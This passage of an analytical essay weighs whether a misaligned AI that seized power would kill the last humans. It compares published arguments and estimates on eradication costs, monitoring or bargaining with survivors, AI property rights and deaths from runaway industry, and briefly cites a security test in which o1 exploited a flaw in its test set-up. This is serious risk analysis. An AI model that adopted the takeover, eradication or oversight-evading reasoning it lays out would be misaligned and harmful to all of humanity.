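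This argument can be reconciled with Christiano's because the two concern different kinds of rivalry. AI systems that compete for human output need living people to produce it. Once machines can produce everything more cheaply than people can, the systems lose that reason to keep people alive, and they may still go to war with each other.

Redwood Research points out that having many AI systems also increases the chance that at least one would benefit from mass deaths. If each of 20 systems independently had a 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit would be 64%. Some of their attempts to take power might fail and still kill a great many people.

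### What would hold a weaker AI back

The AIs with the most reason to kill people would often have the most to lose by trying. *Extinction Attacks* describes a hypothetical attempt that kills 100 million people and leaves no doubt about which AI was responsible. People would probably shut that AI down and hunt for every copy of it. Preparing for longer might improve the AI's chances, but would also give people more time to discover its plans. An AI with a 90% chance of getting what it wanted by waiting would have no reason to attempt an attack with an 80% chance of success.

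The threat of punishment protects people mainly before a takeover, because afterwards there may be nobody strong enough to punish the AI. An AI whose position was still fragile could also need human allies, who would have good reason to change sides if it began killing people indiscriminately.

A misaligned AI's most basic constraint is labour. Cotra observed in January 2026 that AI systems would destroy themselves if they killed the last person before becoming self-sufficient. She counts them as self-sufficient if they could maintain their machines and keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to run everything from mines and chip factories to power plants.

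Current AI is far from self-sufficient. In their conversation, Cotra and Lee agree that sustaining today's AI systems probably takes tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He expects robots to leave awkward jobs for people, such as replacing cables on telephone poles, and those jobs are scattered around the world.

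While an AI depends on human workers, it has a strong reason not to kill everyone, but a much weaker reason not to harm some people. The tens of millions of workers it might need are roughly 1% of humanity or less. The number may be larger, since those workers need others to feed and supply them, but an AI might still need only a minority of people. Cotra also notes that an AI could take over while it still relied on people for physical work. If it eventually needed only a few thousand people, it might find enough willing helpers or coerce others into helping.

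Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, describes how the need for people could fade. At first, removing people from AI production would stop it. Once machines reached what she calls adequacy, production could continue without people, but output would collapse to a small fraction of its former level. At parity, losing the AI systems would do more damage than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise without people, because working with them would no longer be worth the trouble.

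Cotra thinks that by the time AI systems reached supremacy, they could trivially take over the world. They would have no use for human workers, but also very little to fear from them. An AI might have more reason to kill everyone earlier, when it could barely survive alone and people could still threaten it. But it would then lose most of its output, and an AI with a strong rival could hardly withstand that loss.

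## Watching or bargaining with survivors instead of killing them

An AI that feared people could watch them instead of killing them. Under the rule for finishing an eradication, killing them is worthwhile only if the finishing cost *F* is less than (*H* − *W*)/*r*. Here *H* is the yearly cost of guarding people and of any damage they still do, and *W* is the yearly cost of guarding against other threats once people were gone.

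### What it would cost to watch people

Soares thinks it would be easier to get rid of people than to monitor them. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that even several AI guards per person would take few resources, and added that the guards would be copies of security systems the AI already used everywhere else.

A human body runs on about 100 watts. If the guards and their equipment needed a hundred times as much for each person guarded, or 10 kilowatts, guarding 8.2 billion people would take about 82 terawatts. That is about four times the world's present energy use, and an AI that had only just taken over could not supply it. But it is only about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could easily spare it. Guarding 5,000 survivors would take 50 megawatts, about as much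 as a single data centre uses.

The AI therefore seems able to spare the resources for guards if it is very powerful or the survivors are few. This is hardest just after a takeover that has left billions of people alive, when people would also have the best chance of getting past the guards.

Soares's objection depends more on the damage one lapse could do than on the resources guarding people would take. Suppose people have a one-in-a-billion chance each year of escaping the guards and making the AI lose everything. An AI with a discount rate of 0.01% would treat that as seriously as a one-in-100,000 chance of losing everything today. Killing people would then be worthwhile if it used less than a hundred-thousandth of the AI's resources.

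That calculation assumes the yearly risk never changes. If it halved every year as the AI pulled further ahead, the total risk would never exceed two in a billion. Soares imagines clever opponents who keep looking for a weakness, while Shulman assumes the AI is so far ahead that people could not find one. Soares's assumption seems better for the first years after a takeover, and Shulman's for an AI that has been growing for centuries.

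Shulman's point about copying existing systems also implies a smaller *H* − *W*. An AI that ran many other AI systems would have to watch for dangerous ones even if there were no people. If the same monitoring network could watch people too, killing them would save only the few extra resources needed to include them.

Containment also lets an uncertain AI change its mind. It could still kill people later, when doing so took fewer resources, but it could not bring them back if it killed them first and later found a use for them. This is a reason to expect some containment at first, but not to expect it to last.

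### A game in which both sides attack

Bargaining could make leaving people alive less of a burden for the AI, because it would get something in return. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, contains the most detailed proposal. It concerns misaligned AI of roughly human ability, when neither the AI nor humanity can be sure of defeating the other.

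Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system has unwanted goals, the company gains by shutting it down or retraining it, and courts and police would support the company. An AI that understands this expects people to stop it from pursuing its goals, so it gains by disabling those people first.

Salib and Goldstein treat people and the AI as two players who each choose to attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side for good, which for people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The table gives the payoffs, with the AI's first.

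| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and people face the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving one another alone.

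Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down whether it behaves well or not.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on the assumptions that the winner can use whatever the loser would have used and that striking is better than waiting to be struck. If fighting destroyed so much that even a successful surprise attack was worth only 2,500, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone, and peace could last as long as they trusted each other. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

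### Rights that might change the game

One possible remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or retrained. People could still make an AI work for them, but they would have to treat it well enough that it would do better by obeying than by rebelling. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI obeys and gets 1,500 while people get 3,500, and neither side would gain by changing its strategy.

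Bargaining works only if there is enough to share. In the example, there is 5,000 to divide. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it would rather fight, and people must get more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI alone. If there were only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides. People would also struggle to convince the AI that they would keep respecting its rights as the technology improved.

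Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, since the victim of a breach could not sue. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each trade would leave both sides a little better off, and a war would end all future trades.

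Adding trade to the game shows how this could help. Suppose trade is worth *g* a year to each side, and both use a discount rate of *r*. Lasting peace is then worth 3,000 + *g*/*r*, while a successful surprise attack is still worth 5,000. At a discount rate of 5%, peace is worth more than a successful attack if trade brings each side more than 100 a year.

Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade makes peace worth keeping in this version of the game, but it does not guarantee that the two sides will reach it.

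Gains from trade also affect the rule for finishing because they reduce the AI's holding cost. If survivors brought in more each year than it cost to guard them, killing them would not be worthwhile at any discount rate.

But Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of moderate power. They accept that an AI strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. The argument from eradication is about an AI that has already taken over, so their proposal is more useful for preventing a takeover than for predicting what would follow.

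### Whether people's work would be worth their upkeep

Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful to AI for much longer than many expect. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI's time might become so valuable that it would rather pay people to do the simpler work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that comparative advantage cannot guarantee people's survival. He illustrates the principle with two countries, one of which makes both hot dogs and buns faster than the other. Trade still cuts the faster country's working time from 26 hours to 25 and the slower country's from 50 to 45.

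The example assumes that both countries' workers survive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but they were not always worth feeding.

Comparative advantage can make a person's work worth something to the AI, but it does not make that work worth more than what the AI could make from the land, energy and materials that keep the person alive. If somebody's work is worth $100 a day and the AI could make $1,000 a day from the same land and sunlight, the AI gains more by taking the land. It would trade only if something stopped it from taking the land.

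Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He compares asking a superintelligence to give up that light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to give it away. He would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted it and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

Readers objected to Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault because Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. The objection is fair, but it concerns generosity, and Yudkowsky was arguing that wealth and trade alone would not protect people. He agrees that an AI that wanted people to live could easily keep them alive.

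His objection is strongest when machines can replace human workers and the AI wants all the energy it can get. While an AI still depended on human workers, *y* could be much larger than *k* for the ones it needed. But scattered survivors outside its industry would have little to sell.

### Whether AIs would fear being next

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he imagines an economy in which AI systems earn wages and own property, while people live on the income from land and shares. He argues that the AIs would leave people's property alone, even if people did no useful work, because taking it would make other owners fear that they were next.

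He compares people to Alaskans, whose property he values at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and take it all, but everyone else would then feel less secure and have less reason to work. He also points to Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917, and industrial output fell by about 80%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations cannot explain the whole collapse.

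Filan objected that AIs could agree to take property only from those who produced nothing. An AI that still did useful work would have little to fear from such an agreement. Assadi replied that newer systems would eventually make each AI obsolete, so most AIs would want protection for owners who no longer worked.

Filan then raised the possibility of AIs so capable that nothing would ever replace them. Assadi thought they might still hold back, because weaker AIs could respond by refusing to work or demanding higher wages. But Filan noted that an AI could run more copies of itself on any computers it seized, so it might gain more from conquest than a human country does. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the victims might leave nothing worth taking.

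People's treatment of animals is a more awkward test. Somebody who expects AI to surpass humanity has a reason to set a good example by not killing pigs, but Filan believes most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi replied that animals cannot understand trade or respect people's rights in return. He compared humans to an ice-cream seller on a beach, who may not understand how Amazon works but whose property Amazon leaves alone. The comparison is reassuring only if something like the law that protects the seller from Amazon would survive a takeover.

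Assadi himself raised Tasmania as the closest historical case to what people fear from AI. After British settlement began in 1803, most of the island's Aboriginal population died within a few decades, though their descendants still live there. He saw two differences from the future he expects. The technological gap in Tasmania was enormous, and the settlers and Aboriginal people had never shared a system of property. Filan thought the gap between AI and people would presumably become just as large. Assadi answered that people and AIs would have shared a property system for a long time by then.

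The history of the Cherokee suggests this might not be enough. They adopted modern farming and an American-style government, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. The United States forced most of them off their land anyway. Assadi considers this irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason not to trust the government. But the United States went on to take most of the continent, so the loss of trust does not seem to have hurt it much.

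Assadi considers an earlier American policy, associated with Thomas Jefferson, more rational, though not necessarily just. Under that policy, the government would press tribes to give up most of their land in return for tools and training, and then respect their ownership of the rest. If AIs followed that example, people would survive and keep some property, but on terms they had little power to refuse.

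Filan also worried that if one AI seized people's property, others could follow. If each of 100 independent AIs has a 0.5% chance of starting to take property, the chance that at least one does is 39%. Once property is no longer secure, the others have less reason to respect it. Assadi hoped that AIs would police one another to protect the property system.

He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He accepts that such rights would do little to protect people from a single AI that quickly became all-powerful and could do everything for itself. A violent takeover would also break the rule that people's safety depended on. His argument therefore best fits a future with no takeover, or one in which several AIs share power and still need to trade.

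Even a single AI might care what other powers thought of it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI would spare its creators so that superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would trust it. Another replied that if an AI betrayed someone who couldn't retaliate, its equals would learn very little about how it would treat them. Redwood Research also considers whether aliens would pay an AI to keep people alive. In the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepted that an AI might store the contents of human brains to sell to aliens, but it could do that after killing everyone. There is no evidence that such buyers exist, or of what they would pay for.

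### How much survivors could ask for

Matthew Barnett, who also works at Mechanize, thinks a misaligned AI would be more likely to negotiate with people than to fight them. Wars are expensive, so two rational opponents can usually find a settlement that both prefer. Barnett says the main reasons they might still fight are that they misjudge each other's strength, cannot trust each other's promises, or want something they cannot divide, but he doubts these would apply to people and AI. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes extinction at about 5%, assuming transformative AI arrives this century.

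Even if Barnett is right, a settlement could leave people much worse off than they are now. The AI would reject any deal that was worse for it than fighting. If it was certain to win, people could get at most the resources it would use to defeat them. For survivors of a takeover, that limit is the finishing cost *F*. If killing them would use 1% of Earth's resources, they could keep at most 1%. If containing them would take fewer resources than killing them, the limit would be lower.

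People now use far more than 1% of many resources. Farming alone takes up about a third of the world's land. Even at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8.2 billion people would need more than 4% of the world's land. In a much larger economy, 1% might be worth more than everything people own today, but people would still need to eat while that economy was growing.

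By this reasoning, the large amount of resources needed to remove the last survivors would discourage the AI from pursuing them and make it willing to concede more for peace. But the AI would make concessions only if it had something to gain. If the survivors were as harmless as premise 3 assumes, and had no useful work to offer, it could ignore them. Survivors have the most bargaining power when they are dangerous, which is also when the AI has the most reason to kill them.

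A settlement would also have to last as the balance of power changed. As the AI improved, defeating people would probably use up fewer resources. If the amount fell by 10% a year, then after 20 years people could demand only about 12% of what they could at first, and the AI would gain by breaking any deal that gave them more. People might try to prevent this by arranging for valuable resources to be destroyed if the AI broke the deal. They would then have to keep that arrangement out of the reach of an increasingly capable AI for as long as they wanted the deal to last.

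## Human deaths as a side effect of an AI's industry

An AI has to give people some attention to guard them or bargain with them, but none to neglect them. If its industry makes the whole Earth too hot or too cold to live on, the last survivors will die without anyone having to find them.

### How industry could make Earth uninhabitable

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use any energy source that yields more energy than it takes to exploit, including the biosphere, everything alive on Earth. He recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure in years, that burning the living things on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. The AI could use both the biosphere and the Sun.

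However, the biosphere would be valuable as fuel only early on. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would gather as much energy in less than a thousandth of a second as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. In his reply to Soares, Christiano called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. He thought people were much more likely to die because rapid industrialisation had wrecked the climate.

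Heat is the simplest way an AI's industry could kill people as a side effect, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Industry that released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the sun would raise the average temperature by roughly 50°C. Today's energy use would have to double about 13 times to reach that level.

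Bensinger and colleagues think heat and waste products could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. For heat alone to do this, energy use would have to double about once a week. If it doubled once a year, the process would take about 13 years, and at 2% growth a year it would take more than four centuries. Most of the warming would come late, rising from about 9°C to 50°C over the last three doublings.

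*Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* adds that an AI might cover the land with factories and data centres, or cool its surroundings to near absolute zero to compute more efficiently. Moving industry into space would keep its heat away from Earth, but enough solar collectors around the Sun would block Earth's sunlight.

### Whether the expansion would continue

Yudkowsky acknowledges in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that this argument assumes at least one superintelligence will go on to take all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He expects commercial pressure to produce such a system, because if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

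That explains why companies would keep building more ambitious systems before a takeover. Afterwards, the AI in power could prevent anyone from building a successor, so its own ambitions would matter more. An AI content with one solar panel would have had little reason to take power. But an AI might take power just to stop people from shutting it down, and then need very little.

Yudkowsky also expects training on harder problems to make AI systems more persistent. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test set-up, started the program and made it print the answer.

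The example shows persistence in completing a task, which is different from wanting unlimited resources. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that game-playing programs sometimes stop improving their position once they are almost certain to win. For example, the Go program KataGo lost some games by passing when it calculated that another move would hardly improve its chances.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with a hundred goals would keep expanding if it could always use more energy to advance just one of them a little. He also argues that an AI with modest goals might build a successor with unlimited goals, because the successor could achieve the modest ones too. The first argument seems stronger, since a cautious AI would have good reason not to build something that might overrule it. But nobody knows whether training would produce even one unlimited goal.

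Redwood Research notes that some AIs might not want rapid growth, perhaps because they disliked change. But if several AIs shared power, those that wanted rapid growth would pursue it unless the others made a deal with them or fought them. Even slower growth might not save people, because an AI's other activities could still kill them.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

If the expansion did continue, an AI that neglected people would have to use resources to save them, and the more resources this took, the more likely they would be to die. This reverses the argument about deliberate eradication, in which the resources needed to kill the last survivors help protect them.

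In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that killing people would gain an AI only about a billionth to a trillionth of its eventual resources, mostly by letting it expand sooner. He guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI by something more like a month than a year. He thought the delay would be hours or days if AI advances extremely quickly, a view he associates with Soares's institute, MIRI. People who expect the most powerful AI would then also have to expect it to lose the least by sparing humanity.

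A delay permanently reduces what an AI can obtain, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies gradually move out of reach. Suppose, for illustration, that everything an AI could reach would become unreachable at a steady rate over ten billion years. A month's delay would then lose the AI one part in 120 billion of the total, which is within Christiano's range.

Redwood Research reaches similar figures. It expects keeping people physically alive to delay industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. It also distinguishes three things an AI might preserve:

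- Preserving Earth itself would cost the most, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources.
- Moving people into shelters would cost less. The AI could then boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people survived inside.
- Scanning people's brains and running their minds as software might cost only about a trillionth.

People might reasonably not regard the last of these as survival. Redwood Research counts it as death if the AI does it without consent and the person would still object after thinking it over.

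Yudkowsky estimates that humanity needs 800 gigawatts of power, at 100 watts per person. Earth receives roughly 200,000 times as much from the Sun. The true requirement would be much higher than 800 gigawatts because growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it, but sheltering people could still use far less sunlight than preserving Earth would.

The resources needed to save each person would also depend on how many people were left. Keeping Earth habitable takes about the same resources for 5,000 people as for 8.2 billion. An AI that valued every life equally would therefore have to value each one 1.6 million times as highly to do it for the smaller group. An AI that would have kept Earth habitable for everybody might not do so for the few people who survived its takeover. Shelters would be less of a problem, because a small group needs fewer of them.

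In eradication campaigns, the last animals are the most expensive to kill. Under neglect, the last people could be the most expensive to save.

### Where slight concern for people might come from

Keeping people alive would take so few resources that an AI would not have to care much about them to do it. Redwood Research thinks it more likely than not that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep them alive, either because of its own preferences or because somebody else would reward it.

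The preferences could come from training. Soares accepts that horses survived the arrival of cars partly because some people like horses, and that an AI that liked people would let them live. Christiano thinks AI systems' preferences will probably be messy, like people's, and that there are many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. Human societies give up far more than a trillionth of the world economy, about $100 a year, to preserve the environment, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

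Christiano concludes that we cannot be confident an AI would care so little. That seems right, but human kindness is weak evidence that an AI would care, because the evolution and upbringing that shaped people are very different from the training companies give AI. Developers do train current systems to be helpful to people, but we don't know whether any resulting concern would survive in a system powerful enough to reconsider its own goals.

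The outside reward might come from aliens, or from acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could run simulations in which other AIs wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that spared people. An AI that really had taken over might then spare people in case it was in such a simulation.

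Suppose sparing people meant giving up a billionth of everything the AI hoped to have, and the reward for sparing them in a test was worth a thousandth. The AI would gain by sparing them if it thought the chance that it was being tested was more than about one in a million.

But the AI would also have to consider simulators who wanted something else. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward is supposed to settle what someone should do. Even if more simulators favoured human survival than opposed it, there might be too few of them to make the trade worth considering. We can't estimate how many simulators there are, if any.

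### Whether an AI could care in the wrong way

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as fully aligning it. Giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them with a low weight. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the desire for novelty might make everyone live the same "best" day over and over.

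An AI's other preferences could also distort a small preference for people. Someone who wants to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. Even "free people getting what they want" has many possible meanings. An AI could grant every wish without safeguards, including a wish for humanity's destruction. Or it could count nearly all animals as people and build a world ideal for nematodes, because they are the most numerous animals.

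These examples show how slight concern could lead to a terrible future, but they are less convincing as an argument that humans would go extinct. An AI that edited people or held them to the values of the 2020s would still keep somebody alive. If it cared what people wanted, it could ask them, and most would say they did not want to die. Soares himself thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he would not count as sparing us.

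### Why a small preference may earn nothing

An AI that cared about people a billionth as much as about everything else might give them none of its resources, rather than a billionth. If each unit of energy were worth 100 points to it when used for computing and one point when used for people, it would do best to use all its energy for computing. People would get a share only if further computing became less valuable as the AI did more of it, or if the AI placed a high enough value on humanity's survival as a whole.

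One reader of Redwood Research's essay used an example to explain how an AI might accept slower growth for people's sake. In it, an AI loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. The AI would give up about eight million stars to save all 8.2 billion people, so it would not kill them for the solar system alone.

Whether eight million stars would be enough depends on how many stars the AI could reach. Suppose it could reach ten billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. At the illustrative loss of one part in 120 billion, a month's delay would lose it about eight billion stars, so an AI willing to give up only eight million would let everyone die. Preserving their minds digitally for a trillionth of its resources would take a billion stars, which is also more than it would give up. To accept the month's delay, it would have to value each person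 at about one star.

An AI with "slight" concern for people might therefore be willing to give up either a fixed fraction of its resources or a fixed amount to keep them alive. If it would give up a billionth of its resources, it would keep people alive however much it had. If it would give up only a fixed amount, it might save them if its ambitions were confined to the solar system but let them die if it wanted the galaxies. The small fractions that Christiano and Redwood Research give are reassuring only about the first kind of AI.

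Redwood Research expects concern of this strength to help prevent deaths from the side effects of industry, but not to do much against an AI that killed people to win a conflict or because it wanted them dead.

### Impatience, races and forgotten priorities

Even an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to save people might not do so if it was in a hurry. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to have by about 0.4%. Redwood Research thinks slight concern for people could fail to save them if a month's delay reduced that value by much more than a millionth, and a discount rate of 0.001% a year is enough to make the loss nearly a millionth.

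A patient AI has more reason to finish an eradication, but less reason to let people die just to save a month. Redwood Research also points out that impatient AIs would be less likely to take over, because they might no longer value much of what they had gained by the time they succeeded, and they would be more willing to accept a deal from people beforehand.

Competition could make even a patient AI hurry. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. Its share of their combined industry falls from half to a third. If the two then divided the universe in proportion to their industry, the pause would reduce its share of the universe by a third, instead of by one part in 120 billion.

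If both AIs paused, neither would fall behind. Each would need a way to check that the other was not cheating, which very capable AIs might find easier than governments do. People would be in danger if the AIs could not reach an agreement and saving people took a substantial share of either one's resources.

An AI might also never get round to saving people. Redwood Research observes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny, cheap goals unrelated to their other work, because someone has to plan and supervise even a trivial project. Redwood thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

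Yudkowsky imagined asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. He argues that even if Arnault spent his entire $170 billion in random payments of $77, he could pay for only about two billion things, and would be very unlikely to choose any particular one. One reader replied that humanity differs from an arbitrary project because people already exist, so an AI cannot avoid affecting them.

That makes an AI less likely to overlook people altogether, but it would still have to act in time. Another reader noted that people now get air and food from a living planet, and that once an AI had started taking Earth apart, both would have to be manufactured, using a lot of resources. If the AI put off the decision until then, saving people might take more resources than it was willing to give up.

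## Comparing the options with numbers

A powerful AI could kill people, watch them or protect them with a tiny share of its resources, so its choice may depend on which option takes the smallest share. The example below shows how easily that choice can change. It measures resources used and expected losses as fractions of *V*, the value of everything the AI expects to have, so a 1% risk of losing everything counts as 0.01. All the numbers are illustrative.

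### Three cases

In case A, the AI is weak. It has ended organised resistance, but killing the scattered survivors would use up 0.1 of everything it values. Leaving them alone carries a 0.01 risk that they will one day defeat it. On average, the AI would lose ten times as much by killing them as by leaving them alone, so it stops short of total elimination, in line with the argument from eradication.

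The AI might not stop for good. If its resources grew a thousandfold, the same campaign would use only 0.0001 of them, and the AI would finish it unless the risk from survivors had also fallen below 0.0001. A growing AI could therefore pass through a dangerous stage in which killing everyone would take only a small share of its resources but people would still be a real threat to it.

In case B, the AI is dominant and indifferent to people. Killing everyone would use up a billionth of *V*. Watching people would use up a trillionth and leave a one-in-a-trillion risk that they defeat the AI anyway. Protecting them from the AI's industry would use up another billionth. Suppose also that the risk would be one in ten million if the AI simply ignored people.

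In case C, the same AI also values human survival and loses a millionth of *V* if people die out. The table gives the total loss from each option in trillionths of *V*. The last row repeats case B with a risk of one in 100 million left after watching.

| | Ignore people | Watch them | Watch and protect them | Kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | 100,000 | 2 | 1,002 | 1,000 |
| Case C | 1,100,000 | 1,000,002 | 1,002 | 1,001,000 |
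| Case B, riskier watching | 100,000 | 10,001 | 11,001 | 1,000 |

In case B, watching people takes 1/500 of the resources that killing them would, so the AI does not hunt anyone. It also has no reason to spend a billionth of *V* on protecting them, so they die when its industry makes Earth uninhabitable.

In case B, the AI refrains from deliberately killing people only because watching them takes so few resources. If it could not watch them, it would kill them rather than ignore them, because killing everyone would take a hundredth of the resources it would expect to lose from the risk they pose.

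In case C, the AI protects people because doing so means giving up about a billionth of *V* to avoid losing a millionth. It would still protect them if its concern for people were almost a thousand times weaker.

If watching is riskier, the indifferent AI kills everyone, since it would lose a tenth as much by doing so as it would expect to lose from the risk. It switches from watching to killing once the risk left after watching rises above roughly one in a billion. A small doubt about how well watching works could push the risk past that point. If the AI was 99.9% sure that the risk was one in a trillion, but allowed a 0.1% chance that it was one in 100,000, the average would be about one in 100 million. But if killing everyone created a risk that large, the AI would go back to watching.

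Slight concern for people would also make an AI less likely to eliminate them. The AI in case C would keep protecting them until the risk that remained after watching them reached about one in a million.

### How much the finishing cost matters

If the finishing cost in case B were 100 times higher or lower, killing everyone would cost 100,000 or 10 trillionths of *V*. Watching would still cost only two trillionths, so the AI would still choose to watch.

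If watching is riskier, the finishing cost does matter. If it were 100 times higher, watching would again cost less, and the AI would stop hunting people. But it would still have no reason to protect them, and its industry would kill them instead. So in case B, a high finishing cost changes how people die, and perhaps when, but does not save them. It could save them only if the AI's other activities would have left them alive.

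### Where Redwood Research's 25% comes from

The most detailed published estimate is in an essay Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in 2025. If a takeover has happened, he gives a 25% chance of extinction and expects about 50% of people to die on average. Most of his calculation concerns whether the AI would be more like case B or case C.

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive is not enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that the motive exists and is enough, which he rounds to 70%.

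He then makes two small reductions to the risk. He thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI would be willing to use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive, and it also might not want rapid industrial growth. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

To this he adds a 4% chance that an AI causes extinction because it wants people dead, or wants to alter them in ways that amount to death. If industry does not cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself does. The three figures add up to 24%. If they are independent, the total is

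1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%.

Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die in a takeover is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

The argument from eradication applies only to killing for instrumental reasons, which is part of the 5% for the takeover itself. If it were right in every case, it would remove that 5% and reduce the total from about 22% to 18%. The remaining 18% comes from industry and from AIs that want people dead, and the effort needed to find the last survivors would not reduce either risk.

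### Other estimates

Greenblatt had earlier given different figures in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, and later revised them there. The philosopher William MacAskill gave his figures in May 2026, in reply to Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). The table compares these with the estimates by Christiano and Levin. Each estimate assumes that AI has taken power from people.

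| Estimate | Chance that everyone dies | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's first comment | 33% | 50% chance that more than 99% die |
| Greenblatt's revised comment | About 13% | 20% chance that more than 99% die; 40% that more than half die |
| Redwood Research's essay | 25% | 50% die on average |
| Christiano | No figure | About 50% chance that billions die |
| MacAskill | Under 50%, perhaps 20% or less, by 2100 | None |
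| Levin | 78%, including futures with a tiny captive remnant | 89% die on average |

Greenblatt first thought that if an AI killed more than 99% of people, there was a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Two-thirds of his original 50% is 33%. He did not repeat that ratio when he revised his figures, but applying it to the new 20% gives 13%.

He became less optimistic again after publishing the essay. In the comments on Redwood Research's essay, he put the chance that industry kills most people at about 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. The 25% probably refers to industry alone, since his overall figure was already 25%. If so, using it in place of the original 15% raises the overall chance of extinction to about 32%. He said that much of the change was due to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

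Greenblatt's estimate has therefore ranged from about 13% to 33%. He called the essay "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, so a difference of ten percentage points between two people's estimates may not mean much.

MacAskill's reasoning comes closest to the argument from eradication. He says an AI seeking power would not need to kill everyone, and that doing so deliberately would be wasteful. But he relies mainly on how few resources people need. He estimates that sustaining all of present civilisation takes about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so people could survive even if only a tiny fraction of AIs cared slightly about them. He also recommends Greenblatt's essay as probably the best work on the subject, so their estimates are not fully independent.

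### Why the estimates differ

The largest disagreement is over whether an AI would have any reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance that it would at 85%, but one reader of Redwood Research's essay could not go above 10–15%. Using 15% in Greenblatt's calculation lowers the chance that such a motive exists and is strong enough from about 70% to 12%. Industry could then kill a high fraction of humanity in up to 88% of takeovers. If it killed everyone in the same proportion of those cases as Greenblatt assumes, the overall chance of extinction would be about 57%. This one change more than doubles his estimate, whereas fully accepting the argument from eradication would reduce it by about four percentage points.

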